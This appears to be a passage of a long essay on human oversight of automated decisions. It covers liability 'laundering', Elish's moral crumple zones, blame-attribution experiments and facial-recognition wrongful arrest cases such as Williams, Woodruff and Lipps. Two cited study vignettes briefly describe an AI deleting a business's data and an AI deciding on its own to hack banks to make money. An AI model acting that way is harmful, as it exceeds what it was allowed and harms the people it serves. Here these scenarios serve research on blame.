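The definition is harder to apply to a director who sincerely believes that the clerks catch nearly all the errors. Such a director could still meet it without having planned to hide, because it requires only that the director let the process block questions. Believing in the clerks explains why the director kept the system running, but not why the director chose the threshold. A director who answers every question about the threshold by praising the clerks is still blocking an explanation of that choice, even if the praise is sincere.

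A sincere director who explains those choices and the grounds for trusting the clerks is not laundering, even if that trust proves misplaced. The fault may be negligence if nobody ever tested the clerks. But suppose the agency then plants 50 wrong flags in the clerks' ordinary work and they cancel only four. If the director keeps citing their review as a safeguard without mentioning the test, it is very hard to call this an honest mistake.

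The AMS does not fit the definition of laundering well, because it defended AMAS in its own name for five years and its head publicly supported the project. The effect in *Loomis* is closer to laundering. A defendant wanted to know how a company had calculated his score, and the court's answer relied heavily on the judge's freedom to disregard the score. The company never had to explain its method. But the justices gave that answer, not the company, and the company may have kept its method a trade secret simply to protect its business.

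### Evidence of motive

Northpointe, Allegheny County and the AMS all cited human review when defending their systems, but their statements do not show that anyone added the review for that purpose. An agency that sincerely wanted to catch errors would say the same things.

Internal documents would be the best evidence of why an agency added a reviewer. An official might propose one in a memo so that Article 22 would not apply to a system, or write in an email that somebody other than the director needs to sign. If an agency adds a reviewer the week after receiving legal advice, and gives that person no records and 30 seconds for each case, it probably did not add the reviewer to correct errors. It would also be hard to excuse an agency that had measured its reviewers' failures and continued to advertise the reviewers as a safeguard.

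There is very little public evidence of why agencies put people in charge of algorithms. Green relies on the wording of policies and on public statements by agencies and vendors. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many reviewers are stand-ins, but this is not a finding about motive. DHS's exemptions are closer to such evidence, but they concern how it classified its tools, not why it put people in charge of them.

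Review can also become thin without anyone intending it. Spatola warns that it can turn into "procedural theater" as an agency introduces a system to save time, managers reward speed, and staff learn that questioning the output is harder than accepting it. The legislators who required the review may have wanted a real safeguard. Spatola cites Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana as states that are strengthening their rules for public-sector AI with measures such as inventories, impact assessments and human review.

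Britain's new law may help show why agencies keep human reviewers, because it gives them less legal reason to do so unless a system uses sensitive data, such as health data. If agencies keep reviewers for those systems but drop them from others, they were probably using them mainly to satisfy the law. If an agency keeps a reviewer it doesn't legally need but gives that person no time to check anything, it would seem more likely to want somebody to blame.

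## The moral crumple zone: blame without control

An agency that keeps a reviewer to take the blame relies on other people to blame the reviewer. Green's last premise is that they will, and that the people who chose and built the system will escape blame as a result. The anthropologist Elish (2019) gives the best-known account of how this happens in *Moral Crumple Zones*. She describes how people may misattribute responsibility to someone "who had limited control over the behavior of an automated or autonomous system", and calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone.

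The definition combines a factual claim about the system, that the operator had little control, with a judgement that the operator did not deserve the blame. Elish adds that the blame protects the technology, whether "accidentally or intentionally". She writes about how the public sees fault, mainly in the United States, not about legal liability.

### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania tried to clear a clogged pipe and accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct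 reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. To save money, they had also told workers to cut corners when testing the valves. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming it "primarily on human error". A presidential commission later described systemic problems at the plant, yet wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish observes that "human error" generally means the operator's error, although humans also designed the control room.

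Thirty years later, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The plane's computers normally prevent pilots from causing a stall. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and this protection disappeared. One pilot pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall, while another tried to push it down. The controls didn't show either pilot what the other was doing. The nose rose so far that the computer rejected its own readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning started again each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

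French investigators listed several causes, including the sensors, the crew's training and how the plane's systems gave feedback. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. They gave less prominence to the fact that Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane.

Elish traces the pilots' position partly to aviation rules. American regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. A separate rule makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft. If the autopilot gives the required time and the handover still goes wrong, only the pilot can be at fault under these rules.

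A benefits agency can create the same arrangement through its paperwork. Suppose a vendor contracts to supply software that flags mismatched wage records, and under the agency's procedure, clerks decide whether a flagged case is fraud. When the software double-counts the warehouse worker's job, it has done what the contract specified. On paper, the only mistake was made by the clerk who confirmed the flag. Elish describes a similar plan by Tesla in 2015, in which the car would change lanes by itself once the driver approved the move by clicking the turn signal.

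### What the car comparison gets wrong

Engineers design the front of a car to crumple in a crash so that the metal absorbs the force and protects the driver. In Elish's version, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. She intends this reversal, but the comparison also has a weakness that she does not discuss. The force of a crash is a fixed quantity, so whatever the metal absorbs cannot reach the driver. Blaming a clerk does not use up blame in this way, so a newspaper can also condemn the director in the same article.

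The operators at Three Mile Island took much of the early blame, but the accident also led to numerous official inquiries. These examined the technology too, and one of their central recommendations was better control-room design. Elish herself writes that the accident profoundly shaped the American nuclear industry.

### Scapegoats, careless clerks and cases with nobody to blame

Suppose newspapers report the warehouse worker's case, and the benefits agency disciplines the clerk who confirmed her flag with 15 minutes and no wage records. That clerk helped cause the loss but had little chance of preventing it. If the agency blames the clerk and nobody asks about the threshold, the clerk is in a moral crumple zone. A clerk who was on holiday when the flag came in would be a scapegoat if disciplined, having had no part in causing the loss. A clerk who had 52 minutes and the payslips on the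 desk but confirmed the flag without looking at them would be a negligent operator, who had control and failed to use it.

It may also happen that nobody takes the blame. The clerk followed the procedure, the director relied on the vendor's accuracy figures, and the engineers built what the contract specified. The agency apologises for "a system error" and closes the file. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, though they disagree about whether such gaps exist.

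Elish links the last two outcomes, because people may fill a gap by blaming whoever is nearest. An agency can close a gap by naming a responsible official for every decision, but if that official can't check the system, the agency has created another crumple zone. To avoid both problems, *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) calls for clear and just human lines of accountability, and for people who work with an AI system to be able to verify that it is functioning correctly.

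An operator can be careless and still take blame that belongs to the company, as may have happened after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. At the wheel was a safety driver whose job was to take over in an emergency. The local police chief soon told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver. Federal investigators then reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. Uber's system had also disabled the car's built-in safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time. But the driver was looking down before the crash and may have been streaming a television programme.

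### Experiments on drivers, judges and loan officers

Elish relies on a few accidents and their press coverage, which can show that operators sometimes take the blame but not how strong the tendency is. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery notes that a grand jury later indicted the Uber driver for negligent homicide, and reports experiments on whom jury-eligible Americans would blame in such cases.

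In the first experiment, 30 people read 16 reports of accidents in which a car's software had told the driver to take over. The reports differed in how often the driver normally took control, how difficult the situation was and how long before the crash the software handed over control. Participants rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI). For two more groups, 100 meant the AI's developers or the company that created it.

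In another experiment, participants read about a bail decision. An AI recommended $40,000 for a 26-year-old Black man charged with assault and battery, when $5,000 would arguably have been more standard. The judge set bail at that amount, the man could not pay, and he spent a long time in jail before the charges were dismissed. Auditors later concluded that the decision may have resulted from racial bias. Participants knew that the judge had to review every case but rarely, if ever, departed from the recommendation. Half of them read a version in which the recommendation came from a human expert instead of an AI.

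| Person who took over | Other party on the scale | Participants | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | AI | 30 | 12.5 |
| Driver | AI's developers | 30 | 12.5 |
| Driver | Company that created the AI | 30 | 15.4 |
| Judge | AI | 65 | 37.6 |
| Judge | Human expert | 65 | 46.8 |

A score of 50 means equal fault, and lower scores mean the person who took over is more at fault. Avery calls the pattern "fumble bias".

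The driving results look dramatic but are hard to interpret. The driver had the wheel when the car crashed, and in some reports had been driving for half an hour or more, so some of this blame may be fair. Avery also did not test how people would judge a driver who took over from another human. The bail experiment includes this comparison, which makes it better evidence. The judge did the same thing in both versions but received more of the fault when the bad advice came from software. The difference was modest, at about nine points, and a judge has far more authority than a benefits clerk.

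Avery suggests that people look for someone capable of acting morally and find only the human. Participants rated the judge's moral capacity at 63 out of 100 and the AI's at 18, but across the experiment moral capacity correlated only weakly with fault. Avery also doubts that blame serves to protect the technology, since ordinary people have no reason to protect bail software. That objection would work against a claim about motives, but Elish's claim is about an effect. A vendor can benefit from the judge's disgrace even if nobody who blamed the judge cared about the vendor.

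The bias may be fairly easy to reduce. Avery repeated the bail story with 80 people and told half of them about research showing that handovers put the recipient at a disadvantage. The average score in this half was 49.4, against 38.3 in the other. However, Avery told them plainly that handovers set people up to fail, and in a real trial the other side's lawyers would contest that.

A larger set of experiments found a similar effect in office work. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, gave about 1,800 people stories in which a bank employee and a teammate, either a human colleague or an AI system, mishandled loan applications. Participants did not know which of the two had made the mistake. They assigned the employee between 7 and 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI, even when they had to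 imagine being the employee. One of the four experiments suggests that this happened because people saw the AI as having less freedom to act than a human colleague.

Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the experiments, but the result was in the same direction in all four. It still falls well short of putting all the blame on one person. In the first experiment, participants paired with an AI gave themselves 48 points out of 100, or about half the responsibility.

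In both the bank stories and the bail story, participants had no way to blame the leaders who had adopted the system. The experiments can therefore support the claim that people blame the human more than the machine, but they can't show that agency leaders escape blame.

### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) included the organisation behind the system among those who could be blamed. They asked 199 mock jurors to judge accidents involving generative AI, such as one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. Each juror divided the fault between the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

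About 36 per cent of the jurors had given the AI some of the fault. One of them initially gave the victim 10 per cent, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. Without the AI, the company's share would rise to 55 per cent if it had to answer for its AI, or to 47 if the juror scaled up the three remaining shares in proportion. The juror instead cut the company's share to 30 and raised the user's to 45 and the victim's to 25.

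In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the user or the victim. This figure overstates the support for the crumple zone because it includes jurors who merely scaled up the other shares. After allowing for scaling, Nguyen and colleagues found a shift towards the user or the victim in 26 of 95 judgements (27 per cent), which is a better measure of a tendency to spare the company.

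The victim's share rose in half of those 26 judgements. The person blamed for what a machine did may therefore be the person it harmed, a possibility that Elish's account of operators does not cover. An official could easily tell the warehouse worker, for example, that she should have reported her employer's new name.

Other findings fit the idea of a crumple zone less well. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party told another to make money, and the second decided on its own to do so by hacking banks. Participants put more blame on whichever party did the hacking, whether it was a person or an AI. This suggests that clerks are exposed to blame because they sign the decision, not because the other party is a machine.

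Blame can also shift from the person to the machine. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes a study by Hohenstein and Jung in which people knew that AI had helped write the messages in a conversation. When the conversation went badly, they held the human sender less responsible. Nguyen and colleagues also cite conflicting results on automated cars, where one team found that people blamed the automated driver less than the human and another found that they blamed it more. In a study by Lima and colleagues, which they also cite, respondents held both users and developers responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more, which suggests that the public does not excuse vendors.

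### How responsible reviewers feel

Reviewers and the people who judge them may see the reviewers' position quite differently. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen listed six possible responses to each emergency, and software left six, four, two or one available. The last emergency ended in a crash whatever the participant chose.

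People with only one available response felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, while people with two felt about as responsible as people with six. Every participant could also reject all the responses, but they hardly ever did. This option did not make people with a single response feel like real decision-makers, presumably because doing nothing would not save the drone. A clerk whose only alternative to confirming a flag is a slow and risky override may not feel like a real decision-maker either.

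The participants who felt less responsible did not hold the AI's developer more responsible, so some of the responsibility was assigned to no one. This resembles a gap more than a crumple zone. Faas and colleagues asked how responsible the overseers felt, not how much other people would blame them. Together with Avery's results, their study suggests that a reviewer might feel almost powerless and still take most of the blame, but neither project measured both in the same case.

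None of these experiments compared the same harmful decision with and without a human reviewer, which would be needed to test Green's argument. A researcher could tell one group that software wrongly stopped a claimant's benefit on its own, and another that a clerk had approved the decision. Both groups would separately rate how much they blamed the agency's leaders and the vendor, and the second group would also rate the clerk. If the second group blamed the leaders and the vendor less, that would be direct evidence of a liability shield. If it blamed the clerk but blamed the leaders and the vendor just as much as the first group did, the clerk would be taking blame without shielding them.

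### Generative AI in two Finnish organisations

Officials can carry the burden of a faulty system long before it causes a public scandal. Marta Choroszewicz, a researcher at the University of Eastern Finland, spent two and a half years observing AI projects in two Finnish organisations. She studied three generative AI tools for administrative and frontline work, and identified five mechanisms that turn users into moral crumple zones:

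1. People assume that the user will oversee the tool and be liable for the result.
2. The tools are immature, although their marketing presents them as "sparring buddies".
3. Users have to find out by trial and error what the tools can and cannot do.
4. Users can learn little about how the developers made the tools.
5. The tools make mistakes that sound persuasive, so users have to stay vigilant.

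The assumption about oversight would be reasonable if users had a mature tool, proper training and a clear account of how the tool works, but the other mechanisms describe a workplace that does not provide them. Persuasive mistakes are especially relevant to generative AI because a fluent case summary looks like the work of a competent colleague, while a fraud score of 84 is only a number. The British social worker caught Copilot's mistaken summary because she read it closely, but the more closely users have to read, the less time the tool saves.

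Choroszewicz concludes that these arrangements tend to shield the tools from wider scrutiny. A related study by Choroszewicz and Antti Rannisto shows how this can happen. They followed a generative AI project in public administration for nearly a year and a half, according to the University of Eastern Finland. The tool was not accurate or consistent enough, but the team treated its failures as expected steps in a learning process. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI projects persist in public administration, even when AI tools fail* reports that the team then shifted its attention from the tool's technical limits to the changes that users and the organisation would have to make.

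In some ways this is better evidence of a protective effect than newspaper headlines are, because the researchers watched attention move from the tool to its users as it happened. But the shift protected a project that might otherwise have been stopped, which is different from protecting a director from blame after someone has been harmed. The five mechanisms also mainly concern who has to be careful, rather than whom people blame.

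### When the label fits

Elish assumes part of what she has to show when she calls the blame "misattributed." She offers no way to measure how much blame an operator deserves, and her cases leave room for disagreement. She writes that the Air France pilots should at first have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall, but also that the system had in many ways disempowered them. A reader who believes any airline pilot should be able to recover from a stall could accept every fact in her account and still think most of the blame was fair.

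Comparing people is more helpful than asking what one person deserved. Elish writes that blaming operators can obscure others with "equal if not greater control". So an operator is in a crumple zone if they get more blame than someone who had at least as much control. To apply this test fairly, an investigator has to establish who had control before looking at who took the blame, because otherwise every blamed operator will start to look like a victim.

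The test with 50 planted wrong flags could also show how much control the benefits clerks have. If most clerks cancel 45 of them and one clerk, with the same time and records, cancels only five, that clerk is probably responsible for the failures. If every clerk cancels about five, either the job is close to impossible or the whole office is careless. The agency can find out which by giving the clerks 40 minutes for each flag and access to the wage records. If they then cancel 45, the people who set the original conditions had more control over the errors than any clerk did.

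A clerk with little control is in a moral crumple zone only if the clerk also gets the blame. Elish describes a case from the 1980s in which the blame went elsewhere. A radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. When a technician entered certain commands too quickly, the machine delivered a dose but indicated that it had not, so the technician gave another. The technicians' actions were part of the cause, but patients and their families sued the manufacturer, and the New York Times blamed a "computer mistake" in a headline.

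Elish gives several reasons why the technicians escaped blame. The machine had plainly failed to work as designed, and they had no way of knowing it. The accidents also became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already spent months looking into the causes. She expects crumple zones to form mostly right after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has examined the system. If she is right, a detective whose facial recognition match leads to a wrongful arrest is more likely to be blamed than a clerk in a benefits scandal that takes years to emerge.

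## Wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches

Policing fits Elish's prediction about timing, because the arrest of an innocent person becomes news long before anyone has examined the software. It is also a hard test of the claim that blame falls on people with little control, because detectives have more control than benefits clerks, who can do little more than confirm or cancel a flag. A detective can interview witnesses, visit a suspect's home and decide whether to ask for a warrant.

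CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. Most of the detail about these arrests comes from lawsuits, so the public usually knows whom the victims sued but often doesn't know whom the police disciplined.

### How a search produces a lead

A search begins with a still image of an unknown person, usually from security video. Software compares the face with photos in a database, such as mug shots or driving licence photos, and returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity. An examiner looks through the list and may pick one person, whose name goes to the detective as an "investigative lead".

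The culprit may not be in the database. Detroit's police manual, which is part of the settlement in *Williams v. City of Detroit* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024), requires each lead report to warn that any result is false if the database has no photo of the suspect. The report must also warn that a result is not a positive identification and that police must establish any connection to the crime through "further independent investigation".

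Vendors issue similar warnings. Clearview AI describes its results as investigative leads only, according to *State v. Tolbert*, a case summary from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. The association accuses an Ohio detective of presenting a Clearview result to a judge as a positive identification to get a warrant to search a man's home.

This "lead only" rule is sound advice, but it also determines who answers for a mistake. The vendor promises only to find similar faces and the examiner offers only a lead, so the detective who requests an arrest warrant is the first person to claim that an innocent lookalike committed the crime. The detective could easily become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone if they had little chance of discovering the error.

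The rule doesn't specify how much checking is enough. Detroit detectives used a photo lineup, in which a witness sees the suspect's picture among pictures of other people. The lineup isn't independent evidence, because the facial recognition search had already selected the suspect for looking like the culprit.

Suppose one person in 10,000 resembles a robber closely enough to fool the victim. If police suspect an innocent man because he parked near the scene, there is a one in 10,000 chance that he looks that much like the robber. If they search 500,000 photos that do not include the robber, about 50 of the people pictured will look that much like him, and the software is designed to find them. The victim may then pick out an innocent person in good faith. The software match and the victim's identification will seem to be two pieces of evidence, but both rest on the same resemblance.

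### Suing a detective and suing a city

A person whom police have wrongly arrested can sue under Section 1983, a federal statute that allows claims against officials who violate constitutional rights. The Fourth Amendment requires probable cause for an arrest, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime. An innocent person can still lose the case, because police may have had probable cause to arrest them.

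Individual officers can also claim qualified immunity. Judge Judith Levy of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan set out the test in *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2025). An official has to pay damages only if they violated a right so clearly established at the time that any reasonable official would have known the conduct was unlawful. The claimant usually has to find an earlier case with similar facts. This favours officers who use a new technology, since the first victims have no earlier case to cite.

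Cities cannot claim qualified immunity, but the Supreme Court held in *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) that a city is not liable merely because it employed the officer. The claimant must show that the city's own policy, custom or failure to train its staff caused the violation. A failure to train counts only if the city was deliberately indifferent to the risk, which is much harder to prove than a careless mistake by one detective.

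These rules encourage claimants to sue frontline officers as well as the city, because a claimant normally has to show that an officer violated the Constitution to win against the city. A lawsuit that names the detective is therefore weak evidence that the victim blames the detective more than the police chief. It also doesn't show who will pay, because American cities commonly cover the damages their officers owe.

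### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

In 2018 someone stole several watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Police sent a blurry still from the shop's video to the Michigan State Police, whose facial recognition search returned an expired driving-licence photo of Robert Williams. Detroit police put the photo in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor for the shop. The contractor had not been there on the day of the theft and had seen the thief only in the same poor video, so the lineup repeated the software's comparison of Williams's photo with the shop's footage.

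A detective obtained a warrant, and in January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters. They held him for 30 hours. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) recounts that police showed him images from the shop's video only after he had spent the night in custody. The American Civil Liberties Union, whose lawyers represented him, describes his arrest in its summary *Williams v. City of Detroit* as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest from a false match.

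James Craig, Detroit's police chief at the time, publicly blamed sloppy investigative work, while his department kept the technology. This illustrates part of Green's argument about blame, since Craig criticised the people nearest the arrest.

In April 2021, Williams's lawyers sued the detective, the city and the police chief. They alleged that the detective had left out of the warrant application facts that would have shown the magistrate how unreliable the match and the lineup were. They also alleged that the city had no policy on facial recognition when police ran the search and had not trained its officers in the risks. They sued the chief in his official capacity, which is in effect a suit against the city.

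The parties settled in June 2024. They blacked out the financial terms in the public copy, but the Associated Press reported that Detroit would pay Williams $300,000. The agreement contains no admission of liability, and its public terms do not penalise any individual officer. It does change what Detroit police have to do before they arrest someone after a search:

- Detectives need additional independent and reliable evidence, because a lead combined with a lineup identification is no longer enough.
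- A supervisor must confirm that independent evidence points to the suspect before anyone holds a photo lineup. The officer who runs the lineup must not know which person is the suspect.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on each lead, and two commanding officers must approve any resulting arrest or warrant request in writing.
- The lead report must accompany the warrant request and disclose problems with the original image, such as poor light or a partly hidden face.
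- The department must audit arrests and warrants that followed facial recognition leads since 2017, and notify prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence.

The court can enforce the agreement for four years. During that time, the department cannot weaken these protections.

The new rules are fairer to detectives in one respect, because they define verification and require named commanders to share the decision. They are also much harsher, since any violation is major misconduct, for which the stated penalty is dismissal. A commander who signs improperly presumably risks dismissal too, but the officials who chose the software and decided to keep using it only have to report to the city's police board.

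### Porcha Woodruff and five approvals

Before the parties settled, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff after much the same steps. Many people had approved those steps, so her case is a good test of how much additional approvals help prevent wrongful arrests.

On 29 January 2023 a man stole Laurence Walker's car at gunpoint. Walker had spent part of the day with a woman who appeared to be the robber's accomplice. Detective LaShauntia Oliver found petrol station footage of a woman returning Walker's stolen phone and asked the department's Crime Intelligence Unit to search for her face. The image was not sharp, and the woman's hat hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline.

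The search returned 73 candidates. An examiner, Nathan Howell, narrowed them down to Woodruff, though the court found no evidence of how he did it. Five people then approved successive steps:

| Who approved | What they approved |
|---|---|
| A crime analyst | Howell's choice of Woodruff, as a peer reviewer |
| The unit's executive manager | The lead |
| A police captain | Oliver's request for an arrest warrant |
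| A prosecutor | The warrant request |
| A magistrate | The warrant |

The lineup took place after the lead was approved and before the warrant was requested. Another detective prepared it, using an eight-year-old mug shot of Woodruff. Walker picked her out, explaining that he had been with the woman for several hours. Oliver asked whether he was sure, and he said yes.

The lineup changed the evidence more than any signature did, because it gave the captain, prosecutor and magistrate a victim who had confidently identified his attacker's accomplice, rather than just a software match. But the ACLU argued in a brief to the court that a facial recognition search finds the faces most like the culprit's, so a witness is likely to pick a false match from a lineup. James White, who was Detroit's police chief by then, had publicly acknowledged this danger.

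The five approvals were also less independent than they look. The analyst and the manager judged whether photographs looked alike, and the later reviewers assessed a written request that relied largely on Walker's identification. None of these steps required anyone to check where Woodruff had been on 29 January or what she looked like now.

Officers arrested Woodruff on 16 February, when she was eight months pregnant. Oliver realised on seeing her that police had the wrong woman, since the woman in the video was not pregnant. Oliver testified that a superior told her to keep the questioning short and that she could not disregard a valid warrant. She tried to reach the prosecutor, then told a magistrate about the mistake at that day's hearing. The magistrate replied that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. Woodruff left custody at seven that evening and went to hospital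 with contractions, but the charges stood until 7 March.

Oliver had much more control before Woodruff's arrest than after it, when she knew that police had arrested the wrong person but couldn't get her released. Walker had told Oliver that the suspect's name was Trinidad, and the man police found driving the stolen car gave them the same name and said that he and the suspect were Facebook friends. Two days after Woodruff's release, Oliver asked for a warrant to search Woodruff's phone records. The request did not mention that Woodruff was pregnant or that she had a large tattoo on her arm that did not match the suspect.

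According to the Associated Press, Chief White blamed very poor police work for the arrest. The department has since banned warrants that rest only on a lead and a lineup. The ban suggests that the fault was not Oliver's alone, because the department had not previously ruled out the combination she relied on.

### Why the detective won

Woodruff sued Oliver and the city. The city left the case by agreement in November 2024, and Oliver asked for summary judgment, which a judge can grant without a trial if no reasonable jury could find for the other side.

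Oliver argued that she could not be liable for false arrest because she had not made the arrest herself. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected this argument in August 2025. Judge Levy pointed out that Oliver had led the investigation, written the sworn statement behind the warrant and submitted the request. Oliver could therefore be held liable even though she had not run the search, chosen the photo for the lineup or made the arrest.

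Oliver had to answer for the arrest, but that did not make her liable. An arrest is normally lawful if a magistrate approved the warrant and it looks valid. To win despite the warrant, Woodruff had to show that Oliver made false statements or left out facts, deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that this mattered to the finding of probable cause.

Woodruff's lawyers pointed to three omissions from Oliver's request. The first was the age of the mug shot, but there was no sign that Oliver knew it. The second was a tattoo on Woodruff's upper right arm, which her criminal record mentioned. Oliver had seen no tattoo there on the woman in the video. The judge thought that leaving this out may have been negligent, but the record did not describe the tattoo, which might have been small, faded or out of view. The third was Woodruff's pregnancy, which Oliver did not know about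 when she wrote the request.

Woodruff's lawyers replied that a 15-minute drive to her house would have revealed the pregnancy. That is a powerful moral criticism, but it failed in law because the judge found no authority for requiring officers to investigate further when they don't already know of evidence that the suspect is innocent. The result is rather perverse, because a detective who checks less will also have fewer inconvenient facts to disclose to the magistrate.

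The judge could not rule on whether a match and a lineup amount to probable cause, because Woodruff expressly declined to adopt the ACLU's argument that they do not. The judge called the ACLU's concerns compelling and the arrest "troubling for many reasons". She added in a footnote that Oliver would probably have had qualified immunity even if the argument had succeeded, because nobody had cited an earlier case that would have warned her.

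Green expects human review to protect the agency and the vendor while frontline staff take the blame. In this case, the magistrate's approval also protected the frontline officer, Oliver. Woodruff received no damages from Oliver, and the ruling records no finding against anyone else who had approved a step. This outcome is closer to a responsibility gap than to a moral crumple zone, although the chief had already publicly criticised the investigation.

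### Angela Lipps and a second department's software

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in custody over bank frauds in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Officers arrested her in July 2025. She stayed in a Tennessee jail for several months while authorities there dealt with alleged probation violations from an unrelated case, then went to North Dakota, where she couldn't pay a $100,000 bond. After her lawyer produced bank records showing she had been in Tennessee, prosecutors dropped the charges and she left jail on Christmas Eve, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

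Fargo's police had no facial recognition software, but police in neighbouring West Fargo did, and they were investigating a similar fraud. West Fargo's police ran the photo from a fake identity card that a suspect had used through the software, which returned a social media photo of Lipps.

The software may have made an error, but there was also a mistake about what the search could prove. Even a perfect match would have shown only whose picture was on the card. The banks' security video showed the woman carrying the card, and according to Lipps's lawsuit she differed from Lipps in build, facial features and tattoos.

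In March 2026, Fargo's police department first said that it had used the right safeguards. Within a week, at a press conference on 24 March, its chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted mistakes, as reported in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*. He said his detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also submitted the security footage for a search. He apologised for the effect on the community's trust but not to Lipps herself, because the investigation was still open.

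Zibolski did not single out a detective for punishment. According to the radio station KFGO (2026), he told reporters that he had found no malicious or intentional conduct, that the cause might be "a lack of knowledge" or an oversight, and that there might be no discipline. He called it a training issue and said the state's attorney's office had also reviewed the case. Although that review evidently missed the error, he could still cite it to spread the responsibility.

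West Fargo's police replied that they had shared the information at Fargo's request. They had not sought charges against Lipps, and their detectives did not have enough evidence to charge anyone over the incident in their own city. Detectives in both departments had the same match, but only Fargo's used it to seek an arrest. The comparison is limited because each department was investigating its own incident and may have had other evidence.

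Fargo then restricted the technology. Under a temporary directive, only criminal investigators may use it, and a unit commander must approve each case and track every submission. Searches must go through state or federal bodies, and detectives may not use another department's system. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* also reports that Zibolski's last day was that Friday. But Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026) reports that he had applied to retire weeks before the press conference, so his departure is poor evidence that he was punished for the mistake.

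In September 2026 Lipps sued the city and Lucas Heck, the detective who had requested the warrant, for $10 million. She alleges that Heck failed to investigate properly before seeking her arrest, and that the department failed to train and supervise officers who relied on the technology. She does not accuse Heck of running the search. WIVK's *Tennessee Woman Sues Fargo, Former Detective After Wrongful Arrest* (2026) describes him as a former detective, but that doesn't show that anyone disciplined him. The city denies her allegations and has asked the judge to dismiss the case permanently.

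The chief blamed a lack of training, which is easier on the detective but may hurt the city in court, because failure to train is one of the few grounds on which a city itself can be liable. Lipps would still have to show that Fargo had been deliberately indifferent to the danger, and a chief's admission after the event falls well short of proving that.

### *Osorio v. Kilmer*

A Kentucky detective had less success than Oliver when he claimed immunity. In August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran an image from the bank's camera through facial recognition software. According to *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026), the software matched the image to an old booking photo of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and to another man's Facebook profile. Osorio's lawsuit does not explain why Kilmer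 chose him. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank.

In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. He ruled that the constitution forbids an arrest based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also saw good reason to believe that Kilmer would not have got a warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio.

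The case differs from Woodruff's partly because the judges ruled at different stages. On a request to dismiss, a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and can raise immunity again once both sides have produced evidence, which had already happened when Oliver won.

The facts also differ, because Oliver had a victim who picked out Woodruff, while Osorio alleges that Kilmer had only the match. Osorio also made the argument about facial recognition that Woodruff had declined to make. Levy looked for an earlier case that resembled Oliver's use of the technology, but Meredith seems to have thought the general principle was clear enough, since an officer has never been allowed to arrest someone on an unsupported guess.

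Meredith's ruling could make it harder for detectives to claim immunity in future cases. Michigan and Kentucky are in the same federal circuit, and a precedent that Levy quoted allows judges there to consider rulings by other courts in the circuit when deciding whether a right is clearly established. One trial judge's preliminary ruling carries limited weight, but detectives can no longer say that no court has addressed the question.

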